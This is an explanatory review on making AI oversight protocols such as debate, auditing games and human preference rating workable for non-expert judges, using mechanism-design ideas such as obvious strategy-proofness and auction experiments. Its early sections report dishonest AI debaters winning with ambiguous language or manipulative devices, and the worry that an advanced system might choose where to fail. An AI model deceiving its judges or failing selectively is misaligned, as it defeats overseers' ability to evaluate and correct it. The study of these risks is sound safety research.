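# Designing debate and oversight protocols that non-expert humans can play correctly

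## What oversight protocols ask of the people in them

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which people, often with help from AI, evaluate or reward an AI system's work. Researchers design these protocols mainly for work that the people involved could not check unaided, such as a long computer program or a study in an unfamiliar field. The general problem of overseeing such work is called scalable oversight. Every protocol gives somebody a role, and most of what its designers can prove about it depends on that person carrying out the role as written.

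In one example, a person with no background in computing has to choose between two statements about Frontier, an American supercomputer. The first is that Frontier became the world's first public exascale machine in 2022, able to perform 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second. The second is that it was the first public petascale machine, a class a thousand times slower, and that exascale computing still lay ahead. She picks a statement and rates her confidence from 0 to 100. Then she reads a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Each copy defends one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Afterwards she picks again.

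Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 such pairs of statements on ten technical subjects. The exascale statement is the true one. Reading a debate raised their human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges dealt with a single model arguing for one answer, which researchers call consultancy, and did not improve. Their accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The gain from debate is real but modest, since random guessing would get half the answers right, and more than four judges in ten still chose the false statement after reading a capable system's argument against it.

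### Judge, inspector and reporter

In debate, the person acts as a judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a version in which two AI systems give rival answers to a question and argue in turn. A human then reads the transcript and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both systems to win. The judge only reads and votes, though in some versions she also asks questions or checks a quoted fact.

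Irving and Askell illustrate the idea with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the Bali side answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the Alaska side has no reply and loses. The judge followed one line of argument to its end without needing to know anything about passport offices beforehand. If both debaters are skilled, the loser's failure to find a better line is evidence that none exists. The designer hopes that the most convincing arguments will be for true answers, which Irving and Askell present as a hypothesis to test by experiment. They also guess that debate would correct a judge's errors above some threshold of ability and amplify them below it.

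Early work on oversight already assumed that the judge lacked expertise. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 to find mechanisms that would let evaluators get correct answers from experts in fields the evaluators did not know.

In an auditing game, a person inspects a system for a flaw that another party planted or that somebody merely suspects. That party, or the system itself, may be hiding the flaw. The inspector decides where to look, which tools to use and when to stop, then declares the system flawed or clean. The designer wants her to find the flaw if there is one and to clear the system if there is none. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects people to fill much the same role in routine monitoring. *Cognitive Science*, a UK AISI research agenda, describes an arrangement in which automated filters pick out suspicious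 actions by an AI agent and a human confirms the suspicion before anyone takes a serious step. That human may never have seen the code she is reviewing. By default nearly everything she sees will be fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch the rare problem.

In reward reporting, a person called the reporter states how good an outcome is, and her statement sets the reward on which developers train the system. The most familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes it, annotators say which of several candidate responses they prefer, a reward model learns from those preferences, and a language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reporter chooses between options or gives a number, sometimes with a confidence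 rating. The designer wants the report to match what the outcome is really worth.

Even an honest report can miss that target. Irving and Askell point out that the reporter may answer from quick intuition, lack the relevant knowledge, or face a question that takes more computation than a person can manage. Honesty is also not always the reporter's best move. Suppose two people rate an outcome from 0 to 10 and the average of their ratings sets the reward. One reports 2, and the other believes the right reward is 6. If she reports 6, the reward is 4, but if she reports 10, it is 6. Averaging is therefore not what economists call strategy-proof, which means that truthful play is a best response whatever the other players do.

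### What a guarantee is

Guarantees in this literature are conditional. If certain assumptions hold, the protocol always or nearly always yields correct answers. In *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe the aim of debate theory as finding protocols that lead to correct human judgements on the widest possible class of hard problems. UK AISI's alignment team, in its research agenda, uses "asymptotic guarantees" to mean proofs that a system will meet a specification if the process that produces it gets enough resources. Those resources include the quality of human data, along with training time and neural network capacity. Proofs of this kind therefore assume that the person performs well enough, without establishing it.

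How much rests on that assumption is clearest in a sketch from 2025 of how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The developer would have to defend four claims, according to UK AISI:

- training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game;
- near any such equilibrium the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases, which the sketch calls ε;
- the error rate does not drift upwards once the system is in use;
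- errors at that rate cannot add up to unacceptable harm in the setting where the system works.

The claim about ε depends on what the sketch calls "good human input", meaning that the judges, or a model that imitates them, reward correct answers reliably enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic errors, which repeat on the same kind of question, would not. The institute expects good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the argument. Its alignment team also worries about ε itself, because standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly scattered, whereas a sufficiently advanced system might choose where to fail.

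Theorists usually split a guarantee into two properties. Completeness means that the judge accepts a true claim with high probability when its defender argues honestly. Soundness limits the chance that the judge accepts a false claim, however cleverly its defender argues. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a judge can get perfect completeness by accepting every claim or perfect soundness by rejecting every claim. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove both for a debate between a defender, Alice, and a critic, Bob. If Alice's claim is true and she can break it down in a suitable way, she can always win by arguing honestly. If it is false, Bob has some chance of exposing her in a single run, and enough repetitions make exposure nearly certain.

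Both properties depend on how the players behave, and game theory offers several standards for predicting their behavior. The table below gives invented payoffs for an audit in which the auditor chooses between a spot check and a full search, and the AI system either hides a flaw or discloses it. Each cell lists the auditor's payoff first. Whichever choice the system makes, the auditor's payoff is lower for a full search than for a spot check.

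| | System hides the flaw | System discloses the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Spot check** | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Full search** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A dominant strategy is a player's best choice whatever the others do. The auditor's dominant strategy is the spot check, which earns her 1 instead of 0 if the system hides and 3 instead of 2 if it discloses. The system has no dominant strategy, because it does better by hiding under a spot check and by disclosing under a full search.

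A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium here is a spot check with a hidden flaw, and the auditor gets 1.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other sees it and makes the best reply. If the auditor can commit to a full search, the system does better by disclosing, and she gets 2. She would do better still by committing to a coin toss between the two methods. The system then gets 1 on average whether or not it discloses, and if it does, she averages 2.5.

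These standards demand very different things of a human player. A player with a dominant strategy does not need to predict what anyone else will do. At a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is best only given the others' choices, so a player who works hers out by reasoning has to predict theirs correctly. The Stackelberg leader has the hardest job, because she must foresee the reply to her commitment and then stick to a full search even though it looks worse than a spot check in both columns. A non-expert who only compared the rows would choose the spot check and end up with the hidden flaw.

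In Li and colleagues' protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy, which they consider an advance. The earlier prover-estimator protocol was sound only in a Stackelberg sense, meaning that Bob had a winning reply to each of Alice's dishonest strategies, but the reply could depend on her strategy in complicated ways. They argue that training finds dominant strategies more stably. These results concern only Alice and Bob, who are both AI systems. Li and colleagues model the human as an oracle, a function that takes a question and returns yes or no, and they write that all earlier theoretical work on debate modelled human judgment the same way. They define the correct answer to the last small question in a debate as whatever the oracle returns. This simplification is sensible for counting how many questions a protocol needs, but an oracle has no strategies to choose between and no stake in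 the result.

### How people depart from their part

Real judges, inspectors and reporters can go wrong by failing to see which move is best. For example, a reporter under a strategy-proof rule can do no better than tell the truth, but she might exaggerate anyway because exaggeration has worked under other rules. To see that truth serves her best, she would have to work case by case through everything the other reporters might say, which economists call contingent reasoning. Economists address this failure with simplicity criteria, especially obvious strategy-proofness, which requires the worst result of truthful play to be at least as good as the best result of any deviation.

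A person may also know what to do and be unable to do it. Irving and Askell ran a few informal debates on theoretical computer science with lay judges. One question was whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal (roughly, whether access to random numbers lets a computer solve more problems quickly). The judge misunderstood the question and so picked the lying debater. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking and so never corrected this simple misunderstanding. Clearer incentives would not have helped, since the judge was already trying to pick the honest side. Irving and Askell instead changed the format, letting a judge ask questions throughout a second debate.

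Liu and colleagues found the same kind of failure when they paid people for correct verdicts. Their 369 participants read debates about detective stories and earned $4.50, plus a $0.50 bonus for identifying the real culprit. When one side used devices such as jargon, padding or fallacies, verdicts still moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one language model, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary arguments mislead people. Reporters have similar problems. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences, that anchoring skews their numerical estimates, and that people often stop searching once they find something good enough.

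Finally, a person's goals may differ from those the designer assumed. A rater may care mostly about finishing the batch, or a reporter may have a stake in which behaviour the system learns. Making the rules easier to understand does not help with this and could hurt, because someone who understands the rules well can also see how to exploit them.

We can seldom tell from a wrong verdict which of these failures caused it. An annotator who rewards a flattering answer may have mistaken flattery for quality, or may just enjoy being flattered. Liu and colleagues paid a bonus, which makes it less likely that their result came from participants pursuing a different aim, although fifty cents is a small incentive.

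Psychologists classify these failures differently. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. "Limited counterfactual reasoning" seems closest to not seeing the best move, and "plural and contested values" to wanting something else. The other three are biased and context-sensitive judgement, limited attention and throughput, and verification limited by expertise. All three keep a willing person from doing what she knows she should. The oracle model can represent only this kind of failure, as a wrong value of the function, so a theorem about oracles does not cover people who misread their incentives or have other aims. Protocol designers need to work out which guarantees survive each failure, and in what weakened form.

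### Who is asking

UK AISI comes closest to asking this directly in its research agendas. Its cognitive-science agenda treats the design of human rating as a mechanism design problem, in which the raters know less than the model they rate and may have help from other AI systems that also know less. The institute wants to learn, among other things, whether to weight ratings by the rater's confidence, whether discussion beforehand improves them, whether extra time for reflection improves them enough to justify collecting fewer, and whether people given an AI assistant ignore it or follow it uncritically. It also wants researchers to run whole protocols with human participants, because earlier trials at OpenAI showed that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose errors were too hard to find.

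UK AISI's alignment team lists debate protocols robust to systematic human error as an open theoretical problem, and the institute's complexity theory agenda describes all existing debate protocols as insufficient in some way. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* raises the questions of how much safety proposals depend on the choice of equilibrium concept and how bounded rationality, a limited capacity to reason, affects the debate game. The bounded reasoners it considers are mostly AI systems, though it suggests studying cases in which the human principal is much more limited than the AI agent. Neither the cognitive-science list nor the economic one includes the question of whether a rater can see that honest play is her own best move.

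## When a best strategy is easy to see

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of auctions, school admissions and similar procedures so that self-interested participants produce a good result. Under a strategy-proof rule, telling the truth is each participant's best strategy whatever the others do. Participants who see this don't need to predict one another, but it is much easier to see under some strategy-proof rules than others. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Shengwu Li (2017) proposed a definition that separates the easy rules from the hard ones. Most later research on simplicity builds on this definition or disputes it.

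### One bidder, two auctions

Suppose a bidder values a painting at $40. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, everyone hands in one bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The bidder's payoff is $40 minus the price if she wins, and zero if she loses. Bidding $40 is a dominant strategy. To see that $50 is no better, she has to compare the two bids case by case:

| Highest rival bid | Payoff from bidding $40 | Payoff from bidding $50 |
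|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | $10 |
| $45 | $0 | −$5 |
| $60 | $0 | $0 |

In a second-price auction, a bidder who values a painting at $40 may consider bidding $50. The higher bid improves her chance of winning, but it changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $40 and $50, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) uses a similar bidder to show how tempting it is to skip this case-by-case reasoning. If she only considers the possible outcomes of each bid, she notices that bidding $50 could win the painting for $5 and that bidding $40 could lose it, so the higher bid can look better.

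In an ascending auction, the price starts low and rises in steps of $1. At each step every remaining bidder stays in or quits for good, and the last one left wins at the current price. If our bidder quits at $30, she gets nothing. If she stays and plans to quit at $40, she either wins at a price between $30 and $40 or gets nothing, so staying can't turn out worse than quitting. Once the price reaches $41, she can only win at a loss, so quitting is at least as good as any result of staying. She never needs to consider what the other bidders are doing.

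William Vickrey, who analysed the second-price auction in 1961, argued that it was simple because it is logically equivalent to the ascending auction. Choosing when to quit an ascending auction amounts to choosing a bid, and the last rival to quit sets the price. The two auctions therefore have the same table of strategies and payoffs, so any definition of simplicity that distinguishes them has to account for when people move and what they know at the time.

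### The definition

In game theory, an information set is a point at which a player has to act, described by what she knows there. A strategy *S* names an action for each of her information sets. An information set is an earliest point of departure between *S* and another strategy *S*′ if the two prescribe different actions there and she could reach it while playing either one. After that point, her own record of moves differs between the two strategies, so she can't reach the same later information set under both.

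Write *u*(*S*, *S*<sub>−i</sub>) for the player's payoff when she plays *S* and the others play *S*<sub>−i</sub>. In the ordinary sense, *S* is dominant if, for every *S*′ and every *S*<sub>−i</sub>,

*u*(*S*′, *S*<sub>−i</sub>) ≤ *u*(*S*, *S*<sub>−i</sub>).

If the game includes chance moves, these payoffs are averages over them. By Li's definition, *S* is obviously dominant if, for every *S*′ and at every earliest point of departure *I*,

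sup *u*(*h*, *S*′, *S*<sub>−i</sub>, *d*) ≤ inf *u*(*h*, *S*, *S*<sub>−i</sub>, *d*).

Here *h* is any history of play that could have led to *I*, and *d* is any result of the chance moves. The supremum (sup) is the best payoff *S*′ could yield from *I* onward, and the infimum (inf) is the worst *S* could yield.

The two definitions differ in how they treat *S*<sub>−i</sub>. The ordinary definition uses the same *S*<sub>−i</sub> on both sides, so the player compares her strategies against the same rivals. Li's definition lets the rivals and luck vary separately on each side, comparing the deviation under the most favourable rivals and the best luck with *S* under the least favourable rivals and the worst luck. If *S* still does at least as well, the player does not need to compare the strategies case by case.

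In the sealed-bid auction, the only point of departure is the moment of bidding. Bidding $50 can gain the bidder as much as $40, if nobody else bids anything, while bidding her true value of $40 can gain her nothing, so truthful bidding is not obviously dominant. In the ascending auction at a price of $30, the best result of quitting and the worst result of staying in until $40 are both zero, so the condition for obvious dominance holds there. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if every player has an obviously dominant strategy whatever her preferences are.

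Under ordinary strategy-proofness, designers can replace any procedure with one that asks people for their preferences and then plays on their behalf. Under Li's definition, this replacement can remove an obviously dominant strategy. Suppose several people take turns, in random order, to pick one item each from a table. Taking your favourite remaining item is obviously dominant. If everyone instead submits a ranking beforehand and a clerk does the picking, honesty is still dominant but no longer obviously so, because an honest ranking might get you your third choice if your turn comes late, while a ranking with your second choice on top might get you that second choice if your turn comes early.

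Obvious dominance also gives some protection against collusion, because in an OSP mechanism no group of players can deviate together and all end up strictly better off. Li proves this by considering the first member of such a group to depart from her honest strategy. If she ends up strictly better off, then some outcome of deviating at that point is better for her than some outcome of staying honest, which contradicts obvious dominance.

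### Games a player cannot tell apart

Li's first theorem explains what kind of player could recognise an obviously dominant strategy. Suppose a player chooses L or R while someone else chooses l or r, and she prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to D. She might be in either of these games:

| | Game 1: other plays l | Game 1: other plays r | Game 2: other plays l | Game 2: other plays r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
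| **L** | A | C | A | C |
| **R** | B | D | D | B |

L is dominant in game 1, since A beats B and C beats D, but not in game 2, where R does better if the other player chooses r. A player who knows only that L leads to A or C, and that R leads to B or D, cannot tell which game she is in. Without contingent reasoning, she has no grounds for choosing L in game 1.

Li calls two games indistinguishable for a player if her information sets and actions in one correspond to those in the other, so that she can have the same experiences in both and each experience can end in the same outcomes. An experience is the sequence of situations she has faced and moves she has made. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant in a game exactly when the corresponding strategy is dominant in every game she cannot distinguish from it.

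In the first half of the proof, Li supposes that a player's strategy *S* is not obviously dominant, so at some point of departure the best result of a deviation *S*′ beats the worst result of *S*. Li then constructs a second game in which the other players follow a script. The script gives the player the best result of *S*′ if she departs from *S* at that point, and the worst result of *S* if she doesn't. The new game also contains a copy of the original, on a branch that a hidden chance move never selects, so every experience and outcome from the original remains formally possible. The player cannot tell the two games apart, but *S* is not dominant in the new one.

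For the other half, suppose that in some indistinguishable game *S*′ beats *S* when the others play in a particular way. The two paths of play separate at some point, and both final outcomes are also possible in the original game after the corresponding moves. So in the original game, too, the best case of *S*′ beats the worst case of *S*, which means *S* is not obviously dominant.

A bidder in a second-price auction could easily mistake it for a third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. In both, she either wins at a price no higher than her bid or pays nothing. But if she values a painting at $40 and her rivals bid $45 and $20, she could bid $50 under third-price rules and win for $20. A bidder who overbids because of this confusion is responding sensibly to the wrong rules. Many behavioural theories instead assume that people understand the rules but misjudge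 the other players. Those theories predict almost no mistakes in a strategy-proof mechanism, because a dominant strategy is best whatever a player believes about the others.

The theorem also helps designers decide how much they have to explain. In an auction completed in 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their broadcast frequencies. To check which stations could stay on air without interference, it had to solve a problem on a network of up to 3,000 nodes and 2.7 million connections. Li notes that most bidders lacked the computing power to verify the algorithms. They could still bid well, because each station received a series of falling offers and could quit at any point and keep its licence. Quitting once the offer fell below the value of staying on air was obviously dominant, regardless of how the algorithms worked.

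### Promises a participant can check

The second theorem concerns trust. Mechanism designers usually assume that whoever runs the procedure, whom Li calls the planner, will follow the published rules. But a bidder in a sealed-bid auction sees only her own bid and the result. After she bids $40, a dishonest auctioneer could invent a rival bid of $39 and charge her that much. She couldn't detect this, and if she expected it, she would do better to bid less than $40. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could also invent rivals, which might raise the price she pays, but her best choice would still be to stay in at every price below $40.

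Li models this as a series of private conversations. The planner sends one participant a question with a list of acceptable answers, reads her answer, and then either questions someone again or announces the outcome. The planner can make each participant a promise, but only one that she could in principle catch the planner breaking from the messages and outcome she sees herself. Li calls this a bilateral commitment. He requires each participant's strategy to be best whatever the others do and whatever the planner does without breaking the promise to her. A planner can carry out a rule on these terms exactly when an OSP mechanism for it exists.

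This follows from the first theorem. If only the participant can check a promise, the planner can run any game that she cannot distinguish from the one promised. Her strategy is safe only if it is dominant in all of those games, which is equivalent to obvious dominance. An annotator whose ratings train a reward model is in much the same position as the sealed-bid bidder, since she sees her own questions but not what the developer does with her answers.

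The theorem does not show that the planner will want to behave well within what the promise allows. Economists study that question separately, as the credibility of the designer. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) lists credibility and simplicity among the main topics in mechanism design since 2006.

### Chess positions and quizzes

Some games are hard to play well even though they have an obviously dominant strategy. In a chess position from which White can force a win, the winning strategy is obviously dominant because its worst result is a win, and no other strategy can do better than that. Yet Li notes that real players often miss it, even in positions that computers have solved.

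Li's original paper raised a still simpler example, a multiple-choice mathematics quiz. Each question has one right answer, so the worst result of giving it is full marks, and no other answer can do better. A designer could label the moves with puzzles of any difficulty, and the definition would classify the game the same way.

The definition of obvious dominance assumes that the player knows which outcomes each of her strategies can lead to. If she does, she doesn't have to compare her strategies case by case to see that an obviously dominant one is best. But someone taking a quiz doesn't know which answer leads to full marks, and a chess player can't see which move leads to a forced win. A judge who earns a bonus for a correct verdict on a finished debate transcript is in the same position as the quiz taker, so the obvious dominance of her best strategy is no evidence that she will find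 it.

### Looking only a few moves ahead

The chess problem has a fairly good solution. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, drop the assumption that a player can plan all her own future moves. At each information set she has a planning horizon, the set of her own decision points that she can foresee, and she plans only for those. A plan is *simply dominant* if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of making any different move now, given anything the other players might do and anything she might do beyond her horizon. She may revise the plan each time she moves again.

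If a player can foresee all her future moves, the criterion is the same as obvious dominance. Pycia and Troyan call a mechanism one-step simple if its plans meet the criterion when she can foresee only her next decision. They call a plan strongly obviously dominant if it meets the criterion when she can foresee nothing beyond the present move.

In an ascending auction, a bidder who values the item at $40 only needs to think one step ahead. At $1, quitting gives her nothing, while staying in and quitting at $2 gives her between $0 and $39, so she stays. At $2 she reasons the same way about quitting at $3. She keeps abandoning her plan to quit at the next price, but this reasoning still keeps her in until $40, when she should quit.

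With no foresight, she cannot justify either move. If she stays, the worst case now includes her carelessly bidding $60 later. If she quits, she forgoes the chance of winning cheaply. A posted price avoids this problem. If a seller offers her the painting for $30, take it or leave it, her decision settles the matter, so taking it is strongly obviously dominant. Pycia and Troyan prove that, under broad conditions on preferences, in every mechanism that meets this strictest standard, each person essentially chooses once from a menu, and none of her later moves affects her own payoff.

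| | Obviously dominant strategy? | With one step of foresight? | With no foresight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed-bid second-price auction | No | No | No |
| Long forced win in chess | Yes | No | No |
| Ascending auction | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Posted price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-question quiz | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One-step simplicity also excludes some strange OSP mechanisms for allocating goods without money. In one of Pycia and Troyan's examples, two people divide 100 objects by taking turns either to claim an object on offer or to pass. Suppose a player likes object 100 best and object 1 second best, and can claim object 1 on her first turn. Passing is obviously dominant, because the rules ensure that she will eventually get something at least as good. But she may wait dozens of turns before she can claim either object, and she has to reason through all of them to see that passing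 is safe.

A stricter standard leaves the designer fewer rules to choose from. Pycia and Troyan show that for any two lengths of foresight, designers can carry out some rules with the longer one but not with the shorter. For selling a single object, though, one-step simplicity allows every rule that obvious strategy-proofness does. Strong obvious dominance is more restrictive. If there are at least two bidders, each with three or more possible values, it rules out always giving the object to the person who values it most, because no posted-price scheme can do this.

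### Comparing neighbouring choices

The quiz meets even the strictest of these standards, so limited foresight cannot fully explain difficulty. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, makes the same point with Sudoku, which involves no other player or chance move and is difficult only because the player must search through possible ways to fill the grid.

Zhang also gives an example of the opposite error, an easy game that is not OSP. Two players each pick a number from 0 to 10 and receive their own number plus, say, eleven times the other's. Raising your number by one always earns you one more, so you should pick 10, and most people would presumably see this at once. But picking 10 is not obviously dominant, because it can yield as little as 10, when the other player picks 0, while picking 0 can yield as much as 110, when the other player picks 10. A designer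 cannot fix this by changing the order of moves, because no OSP version of the game exists.

Zhang's alternative is to compare each strategy only with its neighbours. Suppose bids in the second-price auction are whole dollars and a tie means no sale. For a bidder who values the item at $40, bids of $41 and $42 give different results only if the highest rival bid is $41, in which case $42 wins at a loss of $1. Bids of $38 and $39 give different results only if the highest rival bid is $38, in which case $39 wins at a gain of $2. From any other bid, she can improve towards $40 one dollar at a time, considering only one case at each step.

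Zhang calls a mechanism local improvement solvable if repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring strategy always ends at a dominant strategy. A neighbour is better if it is at least as good in every case and strictly better in some. The pick-a-number game passes this test. Chess and Sudoku fail it if neighbours are strategies that differ in one move or one cell, because a strategy with two mistakes may look no better after the player corrects either one.

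This classification matches intuition better in those three games, but it depends on which strategies the analyst treats as neighbours. It also counts the sealed-bid second-price auction as easy, though people often bid badly in it. Zhang answers that comparing neighbouring strategies helps only bidders who do it, and a form that asks for a single bid doesn't prompt them to. An ascending auction does, because at every price they have to choose between quitting now and quitting one step later. This is a second possible reason why ascending auctions are easy, and a simple comparison of the two auctions in the laboratory cannot separate it from Li's explanation.

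### Guessing what others want

All of these criteria start from mechanisms with a dominant strategy. In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018), Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li relax that requirement and ask how much a player has to guess about other people's minds. They distinguish first-order beliefs, about what other people want, from higher-order beliefs, about what other people believe.

In one kind of trade, a seller and a buyer each name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. To choose well, the seller has to predict the buyer's offer. That offer depends on what the buyer expects her to ask, which depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on without end.

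Now suppose the designer sets a maximum price of $60. The seller may name any price up to that maximum or refuse to trade. If she names a price, the buyer accepts or declines. The buyer should accept whenever the object is worth at least the price to him. Suppose the object costs the seller $20 and she thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be $30 or $50. A price of $30 earns her $10 for certain, and a price of $50 earns her $30 half the time, or $15 on average, so she asks for $50. To choose this price, she needs only a belief about the buyer's preferences and the assumption that he is rational.

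Börgers and Li call a mechanism strategically simple if every player can do this. More exactly, for any preferences and first-order belief a player might have, she must have one strategy that is best whichever undominated strategies the others choose. (A strategy is undominated if no alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some.) Every strategy-proof mechanism qualifies, and so do others that designers may prefer. Economists had already shown that a strategy-proof, voluntary and self-financing mechanism for trade between two people must use a price fixed without regard to what either of them knows. A fixed price of $60 would never produce a sale to the buyer in this example, but the capped price sometimes does.

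The gain is larger in voting. With three or more possible outcomes and no restriction on preferences, a strategy-proof voting rule has to be a dictatorship. But a committee could let its chair choose two options and then decide between them by majority vote. The members should vote for the option they prefer. The chair has no dominant strategy but needs only first-order beliefs about the members' preferences, so the mechanism is strategically simple.

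Strategic simplicity does not help people with contingent reasoning. Any mechanism with a dominant strategy is strategically simple, including the sealed-bid second-price auction, but the bidder may still not see why she should bid $40.

### What obviousness costs

When auctioning a single object, a designer gives up very little by requiring obvious strategy-proofness, since the ascending auction gives the same result as the sealed-bid one. In other settings, the designer may have to give up a great deal.

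Top trading cycles is a standard method for exchanging goods without money. Each person starts with one object and points to the owner of the object she likes best. When the pointing forms a loop, the people in it trade and leave, and the rest point again. The method is strategy-proof, but Li proves that with three or more people it has no obviously strategy-proof (OSP) version.

His proof needs only three people. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy own objects A, B and C, and each likes their own object least. Someone has to be the first to answer a question that affects the outcome. Suppose it is Ann, who prefers B to C and C to A. If she says so truthfully, Bob and Cy may want each other's objects, which leaves her with A. If she pretends to prefer C, Cy may want A, and she gets C. Because the best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty, honesty is not obviously her best strategy.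 The same argument applies if Bob or Cy answers first.

Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, obtain a similar result for methods that assign students to schools and doctors to hospitals. A matching is stable if no student and school would both rather have each other than what they got. The usual method, deferred acceptance, has students apply in order of preference while schools provisionally hold the best applicants so far, and it is strategy-proof for the students. But with at least three students and three schools, no stable method is OSP for some school priorities.

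In their example, each school has one place and the priorities rotate. School X ranks the students Dina, Eli, Finn; school Y ranks them Eli, Finn, Dina; and school Z ranks them Finn, Dina, Eli. Dina's true order is Y, X, Z. If she reports it, she may lose Y to Finn and end up at X. If she reports Z, Y, X instead, Finn may lose X to Eli and then displace her from Z, which sends her to Y, her real favourite. As before, the argument applies equally to whoever answers first.

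An exception is when all the schools rank students in the same order. The students can then choose in that order, which is OSP, and Ashlagi and Gonczarowski extend this to priorities that contain no cycles of a certain kind. But in large markets with random priorities, an OSP stable method almost certainly doesn't exist. They suggest that better explanations may therefore fail to prevent the mistakes people make under deferred acceptance, and that organisers need participants' trust. That conclusion seems too strong, because it follows only if the worst-against-best comparison is the only way to recognise a dominant strategy. By Zhang's criterion, students can usually recognise the dominant strategy in deferred acceptance more easily by considering swaps of adjacent schools in a ranking, and a good explanation might help them do so.

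The restrictions are even tighter for collective decisions. Pycia and Troyan show that when voters may rank the outcomes in any order, an OSP mechanism either lets the first mover pick any outcome that is still possible or leaves only two possible outcomes. In *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, Panda and Pramanik (2026) study groups that choose an act, a plan that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. They find that among rules that respect unanimous agreement, only dictatorial ones have an OSP version.

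When a designer sells several objects at once, the best allocation may depend on how much each buyer values every combination of objects, and sometimes no OSP mechanism achieves it. But if the objects are substitutes and buyers' values are statistically independent, Li notes that an OSP mechanism using posted prices always delivers at least half of the highest achievable expected welfare. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the actual loss may be much smaller, but it does not cover objects that are worth more together than apart. Li considers obvious strategy-proofness too demanding where the participants are expert strategists and a trusted third party audits the rules.

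## How people play games that reward honesty

Requiring an obviously dominant strategy can force a designer to give up a lot, so it matters whether people play such strategies more reliably than ordinary dominant ones. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In an everyday auction, only the bidder knows what an item is worth to her, so nobody else can tell whether her bid is truthful. In the laboratory, experimenters can tell because they assign the values themselves.

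In a study published in 1987, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin compared two auction formats that reward truthful bidding. Each subject bid for a virtual prize after learning what it was worth to her in dollars, and the winner received that sum in cash minus the price. Some subjects played 30 sealed-bid second-price auctions in a row, and others played 30 ascending auctions. If everyone bids truthfully, the price in either format equals the second-highest value. Li recounts that the price did so in 76% of the ascending auctions and in at most 20% of the sealed-bid ones. Bidders in the ascending auctions soon settled on truthful bidding, while sealed-bid prices were still far from the second-highest value after 30 rounds.

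The sample was tiny, though. Kagel, Harstad and Levin had only two groups in each format, and each group counts as a single observation because its members bid against each other round after round.

### Three pairs of games

Li repeated the comparison in 2015 with 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Each subject's value for the prize was the sum of a number between $10 and $110, which her group shared, and a private number between $0 and $20. She knew only the total. Half the groups played ten sealed-bid auctions, and the other half played ten ascending ones. The instructions didn't mention dominant strategies, but after every round the subjects saw all the bids and the winner's profit.

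To test whether people do better in an ascending auction just because they have seen one before, Li had each group play ten more rounds in an unfamiliar variant. It added a random surcharge of up to $3, which the subjects learned only afterwards. In the sealed-bid variant, the highest bidder won only if she beat the second-highest bid by more than the surcharge, and she paid that bid plus the surcharge. In the ascending variant, the price rose by the amount of the surcharge after the other bidders had quit, and the last bidder had to stay in until it stopped to win. Truthful bidding is dominant in both variants, but obviously dominant only in the ascending one.

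Li measured errors by how far the second-highest bid fell from the second-highest value, which is also how far the mistakes moved the closing price. These are the averages:

| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bid | Ascending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With surcharge | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With surcharge | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

If everyone bid truthfully, the winner of a standard auction would earn about $4 on average, so the typical sealed-bid error was larger than the winner's profit. Practice helped somewhat in the standard sealed-bid auctions, but with or without the surcharge, sealed-bid subjects did worse in their last five rounds than ascending bidders did in their first five.

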